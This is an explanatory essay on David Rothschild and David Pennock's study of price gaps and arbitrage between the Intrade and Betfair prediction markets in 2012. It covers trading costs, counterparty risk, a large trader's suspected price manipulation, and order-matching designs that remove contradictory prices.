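# David Rothschild and David Pennock on price gaps and arbitrage between prediction markets

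## How far apart were Intrade and Betfair prices in 2012?

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts on future events. The basic contract, a share, pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. At 4 p.m. Eastern time on 3 October 2012, about five weeks before the US presidential election, a share in a Mitt Romney victory cost 19.6 cents on Betfair, a London betting exchange. On Intrade, a smaller exchange in Dublin, a buyer was offering 29.8 cents for the same share. *The extent of price misalignment in prediction markets* (Rothschild and Pennock, 2014) opens with these two prices.

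A trader with an account on each exchange could profit without knowing which price was wrong, by buying a Romney share on Betfair for 19.6 cents and selling one on Intrade for 29.8 cents. If Romney won, the trader would make 80.4 cents on Betfair ($1 less the price paid) and lose 70.2 cents on Intrade ($1 owed less the price received). If Barack Obama won, the trader would lose 19.6 cents on Betfair and keep 29.8 cents on Intrade. Either way, the profit would be 10.2 cents before fees. Arbitrage is buying and selling equivalent contracts at different prices so that the profit does not depend on the outcome. Rothschild and Pennock call the contradiction that makes it possible price misalignment.

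The gap between Intrade and Betfair prices lasted most of 2012, though in principle arbitrage should have narrowed it quickly. Buying on the cheaper exchange raises the price there, selling on the more expensive one lowers it, and traders should continue until the gap is smaller than the cost of trading.

### What a share price means

The bid is the highest price at which someone offers to buy a share, and the ask is the lowest price at which someone offers to sell one. On the afternoon of 3 October, the bid and ask for Romney were 19.2 and 19.6 cents on Betfair, and 29.8 and 30.0 cents on Intrade. Prices on the two exchanges were therefore about ten cents apart, even though the gap between bid and ask on each was less than half a cent.

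People read these prices as probabilities because a share is worth 25 cents on average to someone who gives Romney a 25 percent chance. That person would buy at 19.6 cents and sell at 29.8. Traders buy when they think the price is too low and sell when they think it is too high, so the price settles where purchases equal sales. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, worked out when that price equals the traders' average belief. In their simplest model, a trader with wealth *y* who believes the event has probability *q* buys *y*(*q* − π)/(π(1 − π)) shares at price π, or sells if the number is negative. The price then settles at the mean of *q*, with richer traders counting for more if their beliefs differ from those of poorer ones. The model assumes a particular attitude to risk (logarithmic utility). Under other common attitudes, the price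 differs from the mean belief, typically by a percentage point or less when beliefs are only moderately spread out.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz were answering Manski (2004), who was much more pessimistic in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* about what can be inferred from prices. He assumes that traders are indifferent to risk and stake their whole budget on whichever side looks underpriced. From a price of π, one can then infer only that their mean belief lies between π² and 2π − π². At the October prices, the mean belief about Romney's chance of winning falls between 4 and 35 percent on Betfair, and between 9 and 51 percent on Intrade. These ranges overlap so much that traders on the two markets might have held the same average belief. Wolfers and Zitzewitz's model looks more realistic, since few people bet everything they have, but the arbitrage works under either model because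 its profit depends only on the two prices.

### The exchanges and the authors

Intrade worked like a stock market, where traders posted offers to buy and sell in a public list called the order book, and a trade happened whenever two offers met. Each contract paid $10, so one contract equals ten shares. Rothschild and Sethi (2015) explain in *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure* that every trader had to keep enough cash on deposit to cover the worst possible loss. They count more than $230 million in wagers on the 2012 presidential race, from 6,300 accounts. Intrade charged a flat $5 a month and nothing per trade.

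Betfair was a far bigger business than Intrade, with revenue of £389.7 million in its 2012 financial year. Most of its customers had nothing to do with American politics, and it barred people in the United States. It used pounds and decimal odds, which give the amount returned per pound staked if the bet wins. At odds of 1.58 on Obama, a £1 bet returns £1.58, so a £1 payout costs £1/1.58, or about £0.633, which is equivalent to a share price of 0.633. Instead of charging a subscription, Betfair took a cut of winnings, from 5 percent for small customers down to 2 percent for the busiest. Surcharges could bring the total to 20 percent for people who often won large amounts.

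David Rothschild, an economist, and David Pennock, a computer scientist, were founding members of Microsoft Research's New York laboratory, which opened in May 2012. Knies, in *Microsoft Research Debuts N.Y.C. Lab*, introduces Pennock as the lab's assistant managing director. Rothschild also ran PredictWise, a website that averaged election prices from several exchanges, so he saw the discrepancy every day. The two presented their paper on 20 October 2012 in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the last session of NBER's *Market Design Working Group Meeting* (2012), seventeen days before the election and while the gap was still open. A draft, Rothschild and Pennock (2012), *The Extent of Price Misalignment in Prediction Markets*, followed on 24 October. The journal version of 2014 adds the final weeks of the campaign.

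### One trade, with its costs

The paper shows both order books as they stood at 1:45 p.m. on 16 August 2012, so readers can follow a trade to the end. Obama's shares were cheaper on Intrade, as one would expect if Romney's were more expensive there. The Intrade ask for an Obama share was $0.569. On Betfair, somebody was willing to stake £7,630 on Obama at odds of 1.58, equivalent at that day's exchange rate to a bid of $0.633 for 18,857 shares.

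Suppose a trader buys one share on Intrade at *X* = $0.569 and sells one on Betfair at *Y* = $0.633. The purchase takes $0.569 in cash. The sale obliges the trader to pay out $1 if Obama wins, and since the buyer has put in $0.633 of that, the trader must deposit the remaining 1 − *Y* = $0.367. The capital tied up is therefore

*X* + (1 − *Y*) = 0.569 + 0.367 = $0.936.

Exactly one side of the position will pay $1, so the gross gain is $0.064. Betfair's 5 percent fee on winnings reduces that gain only if Obama loses, because the trader wins on Betfair only in that case.

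| Per share | Obama wins | Obama loses |
|---|---|---|
| Intrade, bought at $0.569 | +$0.431 | −$0.569 |
| Betfair, sold at $0.633 | −$0.367 | +$0.633 |
| Betfair fee (5% of winnings) | none | −$0.032 |
| Net gain | $0.064 | $0.032 |
| Return on $0.936 | 6.8% | 3.5% |

Those returns are for twelve weeks, at a time when bank deposits paid almost no interest. They exclude the cost of changing money and Intrade's subscription. Three monthly subscription charges come to $15, the gross gain on about 234 shares, so someone with only $100 to invest would have lost money. Larger traders could not have made much at these prices either. The three cheapest Intrade offers that afternoon covered 5,274 shares in total, at 56.9 to 57.1 cents. Buying them all and selling the same number on Betfair would have tied up about $4,940 and grossed about $332.

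Rothschild and Pennock estimate that a trade like this costs a small investor about 3 percent of the $1 payout in the ordinary case and 6 percent at most. The 6 percent combines a 5 percent fee on winnings of nearly $1 with about 1 percent in interest lost over a year. The 3 percent is for shares priced around 50 cents, where the 5 percent fee on winnings is 2.5 cents.

That 3 percent seems high as an average cost, judging by the paper's worked example, in which a trader buys 100 shares at 60 cents on Betfair and sells them at 70 cents on Intrade. The Betfair side has about a 65 percent chance of winning $40, so a 5 percent fee on winnings comes to $1.30 on average, or 1.3 cents a share. The average fee for the August trade is also 1.3 cents a share, with Obama's chance of losing at about 40 percent. An allowance of 3 cents therefore leaves more than a cent and a half for bank charges, currency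 and subscription. One trader who did the arbitrage on Election Day, writing in Overcoming Bias' *Was Intrade being manipulated over the last month?* (2012), also estimated by eye that the break-even gap was about 3 points.

In Offsetting Behaviour's blog post *Documenting arbitrage* (2012), another trader describes staking 1,000 Australian dollars on Romney at Betfair at odds of 4.4 (22.7 cents a share) and buying 4,480 Obama shares on Intrade at 66.9 cents. The costs included a 1.5 percent credit card fee, Betfair's 5 percent charge, and $20 to clear an old negative balance at Intrade. On an outlay of $4,070, the trader expected to clear $410 if Obama won and $318 if Romney did, or roughly 10 and 8 percent. The trader had not hedged exchange rates, so a surprise result that moved the Australian dollar could have reduced the smaller profit.

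All of this assumes that the shares on the two exchanges were equivalent. Election contracts have long rules for unlikely cases, such as the death of a candidate, and two exchanges might settle such a case differently. Rothschild and Pennock checked the matching contracts and judged them identical for all practical purposes. Their 2012 draft put the chance that the payoffs would differ at one percent, which they called conservative. By 2014 they had dropped the figure and wrote that the chance approached zero. In the worst case, the trader would lose on both exchanges and be out $0.936 per share, so a one percent chance of this lowers the expected gain by only about a cent per share. A mismatch could also have paid the trader twice.

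Contracts on other markets matched much less closely. The Iowa Electronic Markets, a university-run exchange, paid on the popular vote, which a candidate can win while losing the presidency. In *How to Make Money on the Presidential Prediction Markets* (Solman, 2012), a former head of trading at JP Morgan warned readers about this risk. It might have justified a price difference between Intrade and Iowa, but not one between Intrade and Betfair.

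### How wide, and for how long

Rothschild and Pennock examined ten heavily traded contracts that both exchanges listed. Three were on the Republican nomination (Newt Gingrich, Romney and Rick Santorum), two on the presidency (Obama and Romney), and five on whether Romney would win the early primaries in Iowa, New Hampshire, South Carolina, Nevada and Florida. They found misaligned prices in all ten. More often than not, a trader could sell a share on one exchange for more than it cost on the other.

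The Obama contract has the fullest record. In daily readings through 2012, Rothschild and Pennock found the Betfair bid above the Intrade ask on all but two days, both at the start of the year. Differences between the two exchanges went back to March 2011. The gap always ran in the same direction, but on some days it was too small to cover anyone's fees. From 14 August to Election Day, 6 November, the two prices were more than 5 points apart on 64 of 85 days. A gap of that size is well above their ordinary cost estimate of 3 percent and close to their maximum of 6. After costs and an allowance for risk, they estimate that a trader could have made a profit of between 1 and 5 percent.

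Other reports from the time also give the prices. Smithson (2012), in *Romney punters start to panic on Intrade*, noted on a British political betting site that Romney had reached 44 percent on Intrade in early September, eight points above Betfair. By 13 September the gap had narrowed, and Smithson thought Intrade was coming into line. Six days later, Solman reported Romney at 33 percent on Intrade and 25 percent on Betfair, again a gap of eight points.

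| Date in 2012 | Share | Intrade | Betfair | Gap (cents) | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 August | Obama | 56.9 | 63.3 | 6.4 | Rothschild and Pennock |
| Early September | Romney | 44 | 36 | 8 | Smithson |
| 19 September | Romney | 33 | 25 | 8 | Solman |
| 3 October | Romney | 29.8 | 19.6 | 10.2 | Rothschild and Pennock |
| 4 October | Obama | 66 | 73 | 7 | Solman |
| November | Obama | 66.9 | 77.3 | 10.4 | Offsetting Behaviour |

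The whole-number entries are headline prices rather than bids and asks, so they are accurate to within about a point. The Betfair price for Obama in the last row is inferred from the blogger's Romney bet.

The widest gap came on election night. At 8:05 p.m. Eastern time, with votes already coming in, the Obama prices were more than 23 points apart. A trader could tie up about 77 cents to collect a dollar the same evening, a gross return of around 30 percent. This figure is a little less certain than the others because prices were moving fast and Rothschild and Pennock had finished testing quotes with their own small trades before the October talk. Real trades did go through that day, though. The trader on Overcoming Bias and some colleagues each made about $500 after fees, and put the gap at 8 to 15 points over the last 48 hours. The gap vanished within minutes or hours of the first decisive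 counts. The post dates the collapse to when officials had counted a large share of Ohio, while Rothschild and Sethi, working from Intrade's transaction records, date it to the close of voting in Colorado.

Intrade had also priced Obama lower than Betfair did in 2008. Rothschild and Wolfers (2008), in *Market Manipulation Muddies Election Outlook*, reported on 2 October 2008 that Obama's chance of beating John McCain was 64 percent on Intrade and 74 percent on Betfair. Both exchanges nonetheless gave him the same 68 percent chance in Colorado, which looked likely to be the pivotal state. In a post for Intrade (2008), its chief executive, John Delaney, attributed the discrepancy mainly to a single "institutional" customer. That gap closed by the middle of October. The 2012 gap was wider in the final weeks than in the summer, even though both markets by then held more money and an arbitrageur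 had only days to wait for the payout.

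## Why did arbitrage not close the gap?

Arbitrage may have offered too little profit to attract traders. Rothschild and Pennock estimate that on any given day in late autumn 2012, a trader who took every mispriced offer visible on the two exchanges would have made a profit of between $1,000 and $5,000. But they suspected that more was available than the visible offers suggested. Traders who post an order reveal their views and risk trading against someone with newer information, so some prefer to watch and wait. Rothschild and Pennock call these waiting traders, and the programs that trade for some of them, the shadow order book.

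### Testing for hidden orders

To measure hidden trading, Rothschild and Pennock ran a field trial in the summer of 2012. They picked two sets of related contracts in which the gap between Intrade and Betfair was wide enough to cover all costs. Each day for eight days, they chose at random which set to trade and when, and left the other alone for comparison. They recorded the order books every two minutes. When they traded, they took matching positions on the two exchanges. They started by bidding a tenth of a cent above the highest bid, then raised their bid a tenth of a cent at a time until they had all the shares they wanted.

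Over the eight days, they invested $3,686 and earned 6.38 percent after transaction costs, or about $235. They put half of the money into a single trade of $1,841.80, which made $135.51 and had no remaining effect on the gap by the end of the day. The other seven trades must have averaged about $260 each, with an average profit of about $14.

There was room between bid and ask on Intrade in six of the eight purchases, and in four of those six Rothschild and Pennock paid less than the ask. In two other purchases they bought everything on offer at the ask and more, and within minutes the offer was back to its original size. On 16 August, for example, they bought Obama shares on Intrade at 56.6 cents, 0.3 below the posted ask, and sold them on Betfair at 63.7, 0.4 above the posted bid. That raised the gross gain from 6.4 cents a share to 7.1. (The paper gives the quantity as five shares, but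 Intrade's unit was a ten-share contract, so it may mean five contracts.)

This is decent evidence that some people were willing to trade without posting orders, but much weaker evidence of how many there were. An offer that refills within minutes might come from many waiting traders or from one person who keeps reposting it. Rothschild and Pennock write that they saw signs of a shadow order book every time they entered Intrade, but the results they list account for only six of the eight purchases.

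Rothschild and Pennock's 2012 draft reports that the gap widened during the day in six of the eight cases where they traded and in five of the eight where they did not. The draft gives the total as ten out of sixteen, not eleven, so one of these numbers is wrong. With so few cases, only a very large effect would have shown up. The contracts were also related, so buying one might have moved the price of the other. The 2014 version includes the six out of eight but not the comparison.

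Rothschild and Pennock extrapolate from these trades that an investor could have made $15,000 to $20,000 by investing once a day over the last hundred days of the campaign. They call this an order of magnitude more than the $1,000 to $5,000 in the visible book, though the ratio could be anywhere from 3 to 20. The estimate assumes a profit of $150 to $200 a day, but their one large trade made less. A hundred trades like it would have earned about $13,600 while tying up $184,000 by Election Day. The gap widened later, so their estimate is not unreasonable, but it depends heavily on a single trade.

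Rothschild and Pennock also never tried to close the gap completely. In the 2012 draft, they speculate that a trader could have made $1,500 to $2,500 a day if the gap had reopened quickly each time, but that it might equally have closed for good. Their trial can't show which would have happened, and the difference in profit over a hundred days is more than $100,000.

### Costs and the risk of losing the money

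Rothschild and Pennock suggest three reasons why the gap lasted. One is that small traders faced high costs and some risk of never getting their money back.

Offsetting Behaviour (2012), written by an economist who traded on the gap, argued that Betfair's charges could sustain a small gap, but that one of ten or twenty points lasted because it was hard to get money into Intrade. Overcoming Bias lists the difficulties. Americans could not use cards and had to send a bank transfer, which took at least two days. Everyone else could pay by card, but only up to $2,000 in the first month and $5,000 after that. Opening an account took another day or two. An MIT student who made money from price differences told PBS (2012) that he would have traded on this gap if Betfair had been open to people in the United States.

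Delays of a few days help explain why nobody could respond quickly on election night, but not why the gap lasted for months, since anyone could have sent the money in advance. Ignorance is also a poor explanation, because prominent economists wrote about the gap and BuzzFeed News' *Place Your Bets (Oh Wait, You Can't)* describes forums full of people discussing how to exploit it.

The other part of the explanation is counterparty risk, the chance that an exchange fails to return a trader's money. Intrade promised to keep customers' deposits in separate bank accounts. In their 2012 draft, Rothschild and Pennock called the risk low because traders would lose money only if the company failed and lost their deposits too.

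Intrade came close to doing that. On 26 November 2012, the US futures regulator, the CFTC, charged the company with illegally offering options to Americans (CFTC, 2012). Associated Press (2012) reported that within hours Intrade told its US customers to close their accounts and gave them until 23 December to settle open positions. Rothschild and Pennock write that it promptly repaid them in full. In March 2013, Intrade stopped all trading, closed every position and froze withdrawals worldwide, citing possible "financial irregularities". Sethi (2013), in *A Prediction Market Mystery*, guessed that the company had mixed traders' deposits with its own funds.

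The Irish Times' *Betting exchange plans legal action to recover $3.5 million* reports that Intrade could not pay its clients in full and had found undisclosed payments to John Delaney, its former chief executive, and to others. Delaney died in 2011, so at least some of the money had left the company before the 2012 trades. Blackman (2013), in *Updates from Intrade*, reproduces a November 2013 statement in which Intrade promised to restore all the money that members had agreed in April to leave with it. Rothschild and Pennock report that every account was eventually made whole. Arbitrageurs lost nothing if they withdrew after the election, though they might have waited eight months for any money they left there.

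The risk that Intrade would collapse would have deterred a risk-neutral trader from the trade of 16 August only if the chance of failure seemed higher than about 10 percent. The trade had a gross gain of 7.1 cents a share and earned about 5.8 cents on average after Betfair's fee. If Intrade had failed and returned nothing, the trader would have lost a payout worth about 60 cents on average. On election night, when the gap was 23 cents and the result was hours away, the chance of failure would have needed to be about 25 percent.

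Counterparty risk probably kept some cautious people out in the summer, but it does not explain why the gap widened as the election approached, since Rothschild and Pennock point out that the costs and risks were shrinking then. It also does not explain why Romney's shares were the ones that cost more on Intrade, because a trader who feared that Intrade would collapse had the same reason to avoid either candidate's shares.

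### Was the profit too small for institutions?

Large investors paid lower fees and could hedge their currency risk. Rothschild and Pennock suggest they did not close the gap because a one-time profit in the tens of thousands of dollars was not worth the effort. Intrade had heavy trading only in political markets, so a firm could not spread the cost of setting up on Intrade across many other trades.

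Much more money seems to have been available near the end, though. Igor Z (2012), in *Prediction Markets*, counted about $50,000 of Obama shares for sale on Intrade at 67.6 to 70 cents on the evening before the election, when Obama's price on Betfair was about 78 cents. Buying those shares and selling the same number on Betfair would have grossed about $7,000. By the following afternoon, according to Rothschild and Sethi, standing orders on Intrade covered more than 750,000 shares across the two candidates. At a gap of 8 cents, an arbitrageur could have made about $60,000 from those orders, provided that the offsetting trades could be made on Betfair.

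The total arbitrage profit available over the last two weeks was larger still. Rothschild and Pennock found that a single Intrade trader supplied 35 percent of all the money backing Romney from 23 October to Election Day, and could have bought the same shares on Betfair for 20 to 25 percent less. Raw Story (2013) puts this trader's losses at almost $4 million. At Betfair's quoted prices, the trader overpaid by roughly $800,000 to $1 million, which the people on the other side of those trades could have locked in by hedging. This is an upper limit, since large trades on Betfair would have moved the price there. Still, $15,000 to $20,000 looks like an estimate of what one careful person could have made with a small daily trade, rather than a good estimate of what was available to everyone.

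Some traders did bet large sums against Romney. Rothschild and Sethi report that the most profitable account on Intrade risked up to $2.1 million, almost all of it on Obama, and bought about half of its shares in the 14 hours before the contracts expired. Two other accounts each bet about $500,000 on Obama. Rothschild and Sethi could not see Betfair accounts, so these traders may have been arbitrageurs or may simply have thought Obama would win. Either way, their purchases should have raised Obama's price on Intrade, unless somebody was willing to keep selling.

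### Trader B

Intrade gave Rothschild and Sethi a record of every trade in its presidential market over two years, with account numbers in place of names. The account they call Trader B almost always bought Romney shares or sold Obama shares, and held nearly all of these positions to the end. It accounted for about a quarter of the money bet on Romney over the whole campaign, and lost $6,882,186.

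About three-quarters of Trader B's volume came from standing orders that other people accepted. Such orders are an effective way to hold a price in place. If a trader offers a large block of Obama shares at 70 cents, nobody needs to pay more than 70 until the block is gone. Keeping the price at 70 is also cheaper than pushing it higher, because the seller deposits only 30 cents a share while the buyer pays 70.

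At about 3:30 p.m. on Election Day, Sethi (2012) noticed bids on Intrade for more than 400,000 Romney shares at 28 to 30 cents, and offers of more than 350,000 Obama shares at 70 to 71. Obama's price on Betfair rose during the afternoon and evening, but on Intrade it barely moved. At 7:30 p.m., pushing Obama's Intrade price past the orders holding it down would have cost more than $100,000, and nobody could transfer new money to Intrade in time. Over the next 90 minutes, Trader B spent more than $375,000 holding the price. Trader B stopped at about 9 p.m., and Obama's price jumped to Betfair's level. An hour later, Trader B came back with bids for Romney at a much lower price, and the gap opened again.

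One of Sethi's readers instead attributed the jump to news organizations calling Pennsylvania for Obama at about 9 p.m. Sethi replied that the price had started to move a few minutes earlier. The trading record later confirmed that the orders belonged to Trader B, and the gap closed when the account left and reopened when it returned. Trader B was almost certainly holding the price down, but could still have stopped because of the news from Pennsylvania.

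### Manipulation, belief or hedging?

Trader B may have wanted Romney's chances to look better than they were. A candidate who seems to have a chance can raise more money, and supporters are more likely to turn out. A loss of seven million dollars is small next to the $2.6 billion spent on the 2012 presidential race.

Trader B's trading fits this explanation. Buying a large block all at once has little lasting effect. International Business Times' *Massive Position On Intrade Presidential Betting Markets Causes Wild Swing* describes a jump in Romney's price that October that lasted six minutes. Sethi argued that anyone who wanted to keep a price up would instead place large standing orders on both candidates. He also argued that an ordinary bettor would not leave such orders open for hours on election night, when better-informed people could take advantage of them. Trader B's orders disappeared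 at about the time the polls closed in Colorado, which Sethi thought Romney had to win.

The main alternative to manipulation is that Trader B really expected Romney to win. One argument against this is that Romney shares were cheaper on Betfair, where Rothschild and Pennock assume someone with this much money could have traded. But Betfair barred Americans, so an American who liked Romney's chances may have had no better option than Intrade. Strong partisan views were also normal on Intrade, where 87 percent of traders never switched sides. Trader B's return to the market at 10 p.m. fits sincere belief or gambling better than manipulation, because the last swing states were closing their polls by then and there was little left to gain by propping up Romney's price.

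Trader B might also have been hedging, betting on Romney to offset a loss expected elsewhere if Romney won. Rothschild and Sethi tested this with the stock market. In 2004, share prices had risen and fallen with George W. Bush's chances, so a bet on the Republican could have protected someone who stood to lose when stocks rose. The pattern did not hold in 2012. During the first debate, Obama's price fell from 71 to about 65 cents, and stock futures fell slightly instead of rising. On election night, futures rose modestly as Obama's victory became clear.

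That shows the hedge would have worked badly, at least for the market as a whole. A trader could still have tried it, wrongly relying on the 2004 pattern. Rothschild and Sethi also accept that a hedge against something narrower, such as the shares of particular companies, might have worked. A better objection is that a hedger would want the cheapest protection available, and it cost more on Intrade than elsewhere.

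Rothschild and his co-authors were not equally confident about manipulation in every draft. The October 2012 draft lists it as a "final concern" and gives no evidence for it. In the 2014 paper, Rothschild and Pennock "speculate" in one passage that Trader B wanted publicity for Romney, and in another "conclude that there was active manipulation". Rothschild and Sethi are more careful in the version of their study they circulated in August 2014, where they say they cannot rule out that the trader simply thought Romney was underpriced. The abstract of their 2015 paper, *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, is bolder and describes a "modestly successful attempt at manipulation", although the text keeps the same caveats. By November 2015 the abstract refers only to evidence "suggestive of manipulation".

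The November wording seems about right. Manipulation for political purposes is the most likely of the three motives, but the evidence for it comes from the pattern of trades. Nobody has published Trader B's identity, location or other investments, any of which might settle the question.

### The gap before Trader B

Whatever the motive, Trader B's trades cannot easily explain a gap that began in March 2011. Half of the account's position dates from roughly the last six days before the contracts expired, and more than half of its losses came from the last two weeks. This timing fits the gap's late widening, which is hard to account for with the other explanations, but it does not explain why Obama was already cheaper on Intrade at the start of 2012. Sethi, who had followed these markets for a decade, wrote the day after the election that he had seen no sign of manipulation before election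 eve. He attributed the longer-running gap to transaction costs, separate groups of customers and the difficulty of moving money.

Rothschild and Pennock compare the two exchanges to dual-listed companies, such as Royal Dutch and Shell, whose shares are claims on the same business but trade in different countries. The share prices can differ for years, perhaps because investors in each country have different attitudes. Intrade's customers were largely American and Betfair's largely European, so different attitudes toward Obama and Romney could similarly have kept the exchanges' prices apart.

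Rothschild and Pennock acknowledge a weakness in the comparison. Shares in a company never expire, so an arbitrageur may wait indefinitely for the prices to meet and may have to find more cash if the gap widens. An election contract settles on a known date, and both exchanges took the full deposit at the start, so an arbitrageur faced neither problem. Local opinion can therefore explain why a gap opened, but costs and risks are also needed to explain why it lasted.

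That combination may have been enough to keep the gap open for most of 2011 and 2012, when a difference of 3 or 4 cents was barely worth a small trader's time and few people had money on both exchanges. It was not enough in the last weeks, when the gap reached 10 cents and then 23. By then arbitrageurs also had to outspend someone prepared to lose millions.

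## Why do prices contradict each other inside one exchange, and can design prevent it?

Costs and counterparty risk helped keep prices on Intrade and Betfair apart, but they matter much less when the prices of two contracts on the same exchange contradict each other, because the trader needs only one account and one currency. Rothschild and Pennock still found such contradictions, though most were brief.

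### Two kinds of contradiction

Contracts are mutually exclusive when at most one of their outcomes can happen. If the bids for them add up to more than $1, a trader can sell one share of each, pay out at most $1 and keep the difference. If the contracts also cover every possible outcome and the asks add up to less than $1, the trader can buy one share of each and collect $1.

Intrade's market on second place in the New Hampshire Republican primary of 10 January 2012 offered both opportunities. Several times in the week before the vote, and again on the day, the bids added up to more than $1. At the peak, a trader could sell the full set for $1.082, a certain profit of 8.2 cents. Just after the polls closed, the price of Jon Huntsman, who finished third, plunged, but the price of Ron Paul, who finished second, did not rise to match. For a few minutes, a trader could buy the full set for as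 little as $0.591, a profit of 40.9 cents.

Most cases were much smaller. On 13 August 2012, a trader could sell 26 shares in each presidential candidate at bids that added up to $1.003, for a total profit of less than a dollar.

Two contracts are conditionally related when one event requires the other. Obama could not realistically win the presidency unless the Democratic Party won it, so a share in the party should have cost at least as much as a share in Obama. On the morning of 18 September 2011, however, a trader could buy the party at $0.491 and sell Obama at $0.501. The trade would have made a cent if Obama or a Republican won, and a dollar more if a different Democrat won. The one risk was that Obama might die, in which case Intrade would probably have settled his contract at the previous night's price and let the party's contract run on, leaving the trader with an ordinary bet on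 the Democrats.

### Limited attention

Rothschild and Pennock argue that prices contradict each other because people cannot keep many contracts consistent at once. When news arrives, they watch the contract it affects most directly and neglect the others.

Their main example is the 2012 college basketball semifinal between Kansas and Ohio State. Betfair had contracts on who would win the game and on who would win the tournament. Before the game, all of them traded with a narrow gap between bid and ask. Just before tip-off, every bid for the tournament contracts disappeared, and none returned until the game ended. Trading on Kansas, which won, took several hours to recover.

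Rothschild and Pennock call this an overreaction because traders could safely have left their offers to sell in place. If Kansas would have a 40 percent chance of winning the final once it got there, a tournament share in Kansas is worth at most 40 cents during the semifinal, so an offer to sell at 40 is safe whatever happens in the game. A standing bid is risky because, if Kansas loses, a faster trader can sell worthless shares to the bidder. Traders were therefore sensible to withdraw their bids, and only the missing offers to sell look like a mistake. Limited attention explains stale prices like Paul's better than it explains empty order books.

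Traders also seem to handle selling worse than buying. Rothschild and Pennock checked Intrade's contracts on the winning party at noon each day from January to September 2012. The total of the asks was further from $1 than the total of the bids on 153 days, and the bids were further off on 100. During the basketball game, the asks were further off in 92 of 159 snapshots. Both counts are weaker evidence than they appear, because the same orders can stay in the book from one reading to the next. But Rothschild and Pennock report a similar pattern on the Iowa Electronic Markets and on the Hollywood Stock Exchange, a game with virtual money.

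An extreme case came on 24 October 2012, the day after the Republican candidate for an Indiana Senate seat made controversial remarks in a debate. The bids added up to $0.970 and the asks to $1.147. Selling the full set would have lost 3 cents and buying it would have lost 14.7 cents, so there was no arbitrage, but buyers got a much worse deal than sellers. Rothschild and Pennock suspect that people find buying more natural and that exchanges make selling needlessly confusing. The imbalance also makes the midpoint between bid and ask a doubtful summary of the price.

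### Putting all the orders in one pool

Exchanges usually run a separate order book for each outcome, even when one outcome rules out the rest. Rothschild and Pennock would put all the orders in one pool. Each trader names an event, a maximum price *p* and a number of shares *q*. The event can cover several outcomes. The exchange then chooses a fraction *x* of each order to fill, from 0 to 1.

The exchange collects *p* for every share it grants, and pays $1 if the actual outcome falls within the event. To rule out a loss, it requires for every possible outcome that

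Σ *x*·*q*·(1[outcome in event] − *p*) ≤ 0,

where the sum runs over all orders, and 1[outcome in event] equals 1 if the event includes that outcome and 0 if it does not. Many sets of fractions may satisfy this, so the exchange also picks a goal, such as trading as many shares as possible. The goal and the constraints are both linear in *x*, so a standard method called linear programming finds the best fractions quickly.

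Suppose an election has three candidates, A, B and C. One trader bids $0.72 for 100 shares in "A or B", and another bids $0.30 for 100 shares in C. If the exchange fills both orders, the sum is

- 100(1 − 0.72) + 100(0 − 0.30) = −2 if A or B wins
- 100(0 − 0.72) + 100(1 − 0.30) = −2 if C wins

The exchange collects $102, pays out $100 and has $2 left, which it can keep or return to the traders. With separate order books, the first trader would have to split the bid, offering perhaps 40 cents for A and 32 for B. Nobody is offering to sell, so the three bids would wait until an arbitrageur filled all three and took the $2.

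Orders can also match in part. If the second trader wanted only 50 shares in C, an exchange trying to maximize volume would fill that order and about 53.6 shares of the first. It can sell the extra 3.6 shares without risk because the two prices add up to more than $1.

The same method handles conditionally related contracts. An offer to sell the Democratic Party contract at $0.491 is equivalent to a $0.509 bid on the party losing. That bid and the $0.501 bid on Obama total $1.01 for two events that cannot both happen, so the exchange would match the orders itself.

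Pooling also means fewer trades and smaller deposits. With a separate contract for every possible number of electoral votes, a bet that the Democrat will get between 200 and 299 takes 100 purchases. On the Iowa market, a trader who wanted to sell a share at 99 cents first had to buy a full set for $1, though the trader could lose at most a cent.

### When there are too many outcomes

The program needs one constraint for each outcome. A candidate can get from 0 to 538 electoral votes, so there are 539 constraints. Rothschild and Pennock see almost no disadvantage to using linear programming at that size. They exclude all-or-nothing orders, which would force *x* to be exactly 0 or 1 and make the problem much harder.

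Contradictions are harder to prevent when people can bet on any combination of results in the 50 states and Washington, D.C. There are 2<sup>51</sup> combinations, more than two quadrillion. A computer that wrote down a billion constraints a second would need 26 days just to list them. An exchange can limit which combinations people may bet on, or use an approximate method that leaves some contradictions in place.

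Combinations also make it hard to find a counterparty. Chen, Fortnow and colleagues (2008) warn in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* that an exchange may find no trades if it only matches traders with each other. The usual alternative is an automated market maker, a program that quotes a price on every bet and takes the other side. The operator bears any losses, though the pricing rule can cap them.

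Rothschild and Pennock tried this during the 2012 campaign with a prediction game called WiseQ, described in *A Combinatorial Prediction Market for the U.S. Elections* (Dudík, Lahaie, Pennock and Rothschild, 2013). Its pricing method came from *A Tractable Combinatorial Market Maker Using Constraint Generation* (Dudík, Lahaie and Pennock, 2012). WiseQ priced groups of contracts separately, which was fast, then checked the prices against thousands of logical constraints. Whenever prices broke a constraint, WiseQ made the arbitrage trade itself. This removed only some of the contradictions, because the list of constraints was incomplete.

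WiseQ also had a trading wizard, a form that turned an opinion into an order. Users chose the type of prediction, the states and the winner, and saw a sentence such as "Democrats will win the presidential election in both Ohio and Virginia", with the odds and the possible return. They could bet against an outcome by buying its opposite, so they did not need to know how to sell short. Rothschild and Pennock hope that wizards will attract people who find exchanges confusing, and perhaps draw out some of the shadow order book.

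The game drew 680 sign-ups, and 437 people made 3,137 trades, about seven each. They bought 514 different bets, 261 of which had only one trader each. That is good evidence that a market like this needs a market maker. It is weaker evidence for wizards, since no comparison group used an ordinary interface.

Later work has made large markets more manageable. Kroer, Dudík and colleagues (2016), in *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming*, replayed 88,000 trades from a basketball prediction game with 2<sup>63</sup> possible outcomes, about 4,000 times as many as in the election. Their program uses rules that every possible outcome must obey, such as that two teams due to meet in the fifth round cannot both win that round, so it never has to list the outcomes. The full calculation gave more accurate forecasts than the WiseQ method when it ran fast enough, but it was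 sometimes too slow, and the worst cases remain intractable.

Rothschild and Pennock blame weak competition, rather than technical difficulty, for exchanges keeping separate books for small markets. Betfair dominated the business, and traders wanted to be where other traders already were, so Betfair had little reason to rebuild its system.

### Who profits from arbitrage?

According to Rothschild and Pennock, a drawback of leaving contradictions for traders to fix is that the profit goes to people with fast programs, who may know nothing about the election, instead of to people with information.

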